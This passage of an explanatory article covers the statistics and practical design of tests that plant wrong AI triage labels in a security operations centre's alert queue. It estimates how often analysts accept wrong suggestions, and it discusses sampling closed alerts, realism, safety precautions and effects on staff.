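| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 30 | 9 | 17% to 48% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% |

Halving the width of the interval around the share of errors analysts catch takes about four times as many wrong suggestions. Adding correct suggestions doesn't narrow it, so a test of 1,000 alerts with ten wrong labels is a very small test of whether analysts catch errors.

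Comparing two displays takes more answers than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one display leads people to accept 30% of wrong suggestions and another leads them to accept 20%, the SOC needs about 290 wrong suggestions per display to detect the difference. The formula also explains why Bono's trial gave a clear result for attacks labelled "not malicious" but not for harmless emails labelled "malicious". His groups had just over 50 people each. Detecting the difference for attacks, 46% against 17%, takes about 37 people per group, while detecting the difference for harmless emails, 54% against 48%, takes about 1,090.

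These figures assume that every answer is independent, which is rarely true when each analyst gives many. If ten analysts each see ten wrong suggestions, a single careless analyst can account for a third of the accepted errors. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is how strongly one person's answers resemble each other, from 0 (no more than anybody else's) to 1 (all the same). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 100 answers are worth about 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 19% and 43%. Bono avoided this by planting only one error of each kind per analyst. An SOC with ten analysts doesn't have that choice, so it should run the test for longer and report the wider interval.

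### Re-examining closed alerts

Planted alerts measure how analysts handle known types of attack. Only a check of closed alerts can reveal attacks that nobody thought to plant, and this check needs a large sample. In the example of 10,000 alerts, an analyst who accepts every label closes 9,930, of which 30 are attacks. If investigators re-examine a random sample of 300 closed alerts, they have a 40% chance of finding no attacks.

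Finding no missed attacks in a sample would prove little, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, where n is the sample size. For a sample of 300 alerts, that is 1%, or about 100 missed attacks among the alerts the analyst closed. Investigators would have to re-examine about 940 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30 missed attacks, which would take about 157 hours at ten minutes per alert.

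An SOC can find more missed attacks with the same effort by sampling closed alerts with high attack scores more heavily. Suppose the 1,000 closed alerts with the highest scores contain 20 of the 30 missed attacks. A random sample of 300 from that group would contain about six of them, and each would count as about 3.3 attacks in the estimate for the group, because investigators reviewed 30% of it. The SOC should still sample some of the other 8,930 alerts, since they contain the attacks that the model was most confident were harmless.

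The investigators shouldn't see the original label or the analyst's decision, because either could mislead them, just as the label may have misled the analyst. Mixing in some alerts that analysts escalated also helps, because otherwise the investigators would know that a colleague had judged every alert harmless.

### Keeping the test realistic

A test needs many wrong suggestions and many attacks, but normal work has few of either. In the 400-answer example, a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, compared with 13% for Microsoft's triage model. The SOC can correct the totals by applying the test's rates to the mix in its live alerts. In 1,000 live alerts with 130 wrong suggestions and 870 right ones, analysts would accept about 39 of the wrong suggestions and reject about 61 of the right ones.

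This correction assumes that analysts would behave the same way with the real mix. But a few obvious errors could make them suspicious, so that they accept fewer wrong suggestions than usual. People also find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. Bono used a sample with 20% malicious emails, compared with about 12% in his random sample from live operations, and argues that the difference would not greatly change what analysts expected. That is reasonable for his task, but it wouldn't hold for a queue where one alert in 1,000 is an attack.

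An SOC can avoid most of the problem by mixing test alerts into the normal queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If 1% of the team's 90 alerts an hour are tests, and half of those carry a wrong suggestion, collecting 100 such tests takes about 222 hours, or 28 eight-hour shifts.

Even if test alerts make up only 1% of the queue, planted attacks can outnumber real ones. Ndichu and colleagues cite a large SOC where about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. If half of the test alerts there were attacks, there would be 50 planted attacks for every real one. Analysts might then assume that any attack they find is a test. Or seeing attacks more often could keep them alert to real ones. The measured rates would then apply to analysts who are regularly tested, and might not hold if the SOC stopped testing.

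Analysts may also recognise the test alerts from an old date, an account that no longer exists or an explanation that reads differently from the rest. Suppose they recognise 20 of the 100 wrong suggestions and reject all 20, then accept 30 of the other 80. The test gives an acceptance rate of 30%, but the rate for the alerts they didn't recognise is 38%. After the test, the SOC can ask analysts to pick out the planted alerts from a list that also contains real ones. If they do much better than chance, the SOC should treat the measured acceptance rate as a lower limit and prepare the next set more carefully.

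Some precautions keep the test from causing real damage. The SOC should never attach a deliberately wrong label to an unresolved alert, because the label could hide a real attack. It also has to intercept the responses to test alerts, so that nobody suspends a real account or sends Tier 2 to investigate an intrusion that ended last year.

### Effects on staff

If analysts discover that their employer has been planting false advice, they may stop trusting correct advice too. Telling them in advance that some alerts are tests, without saying which, avoids the deception but makes the test less realistic. They will probably check more carefully for a while, so results from the first weeks are likely to look better than later ones.

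How managers use the results matters more. If missed test alerts count against analysts, their safest course is to escalate or defer anything doubtful, which lowers the rate of missed attacks but moves the work to Tier 2. Individual scores are also too imprecise to hold against anyone. An analyst who accepts three of ten wrong suggestions has an interval of 11% to 60% and could easily be as good as a colleague who accepts one. The SOC should report the rates for the team and use them to compare displays, time limits and types of alert.

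Analysts should see the answers to their test alerts after responding, because normal triage rarely provides that feedback. The feedback would also replace some lost practice. In the Swimlane survey, 24% of respondents felt that AI had limited their ability to build skills, and Swimlane's chief executive told Muncaster that routine work had been one way analysts learned the fundamentals. The SOC can't retest analysts on alerts whose answers they have seen, so it needs a steady supply of newly investigated ones.
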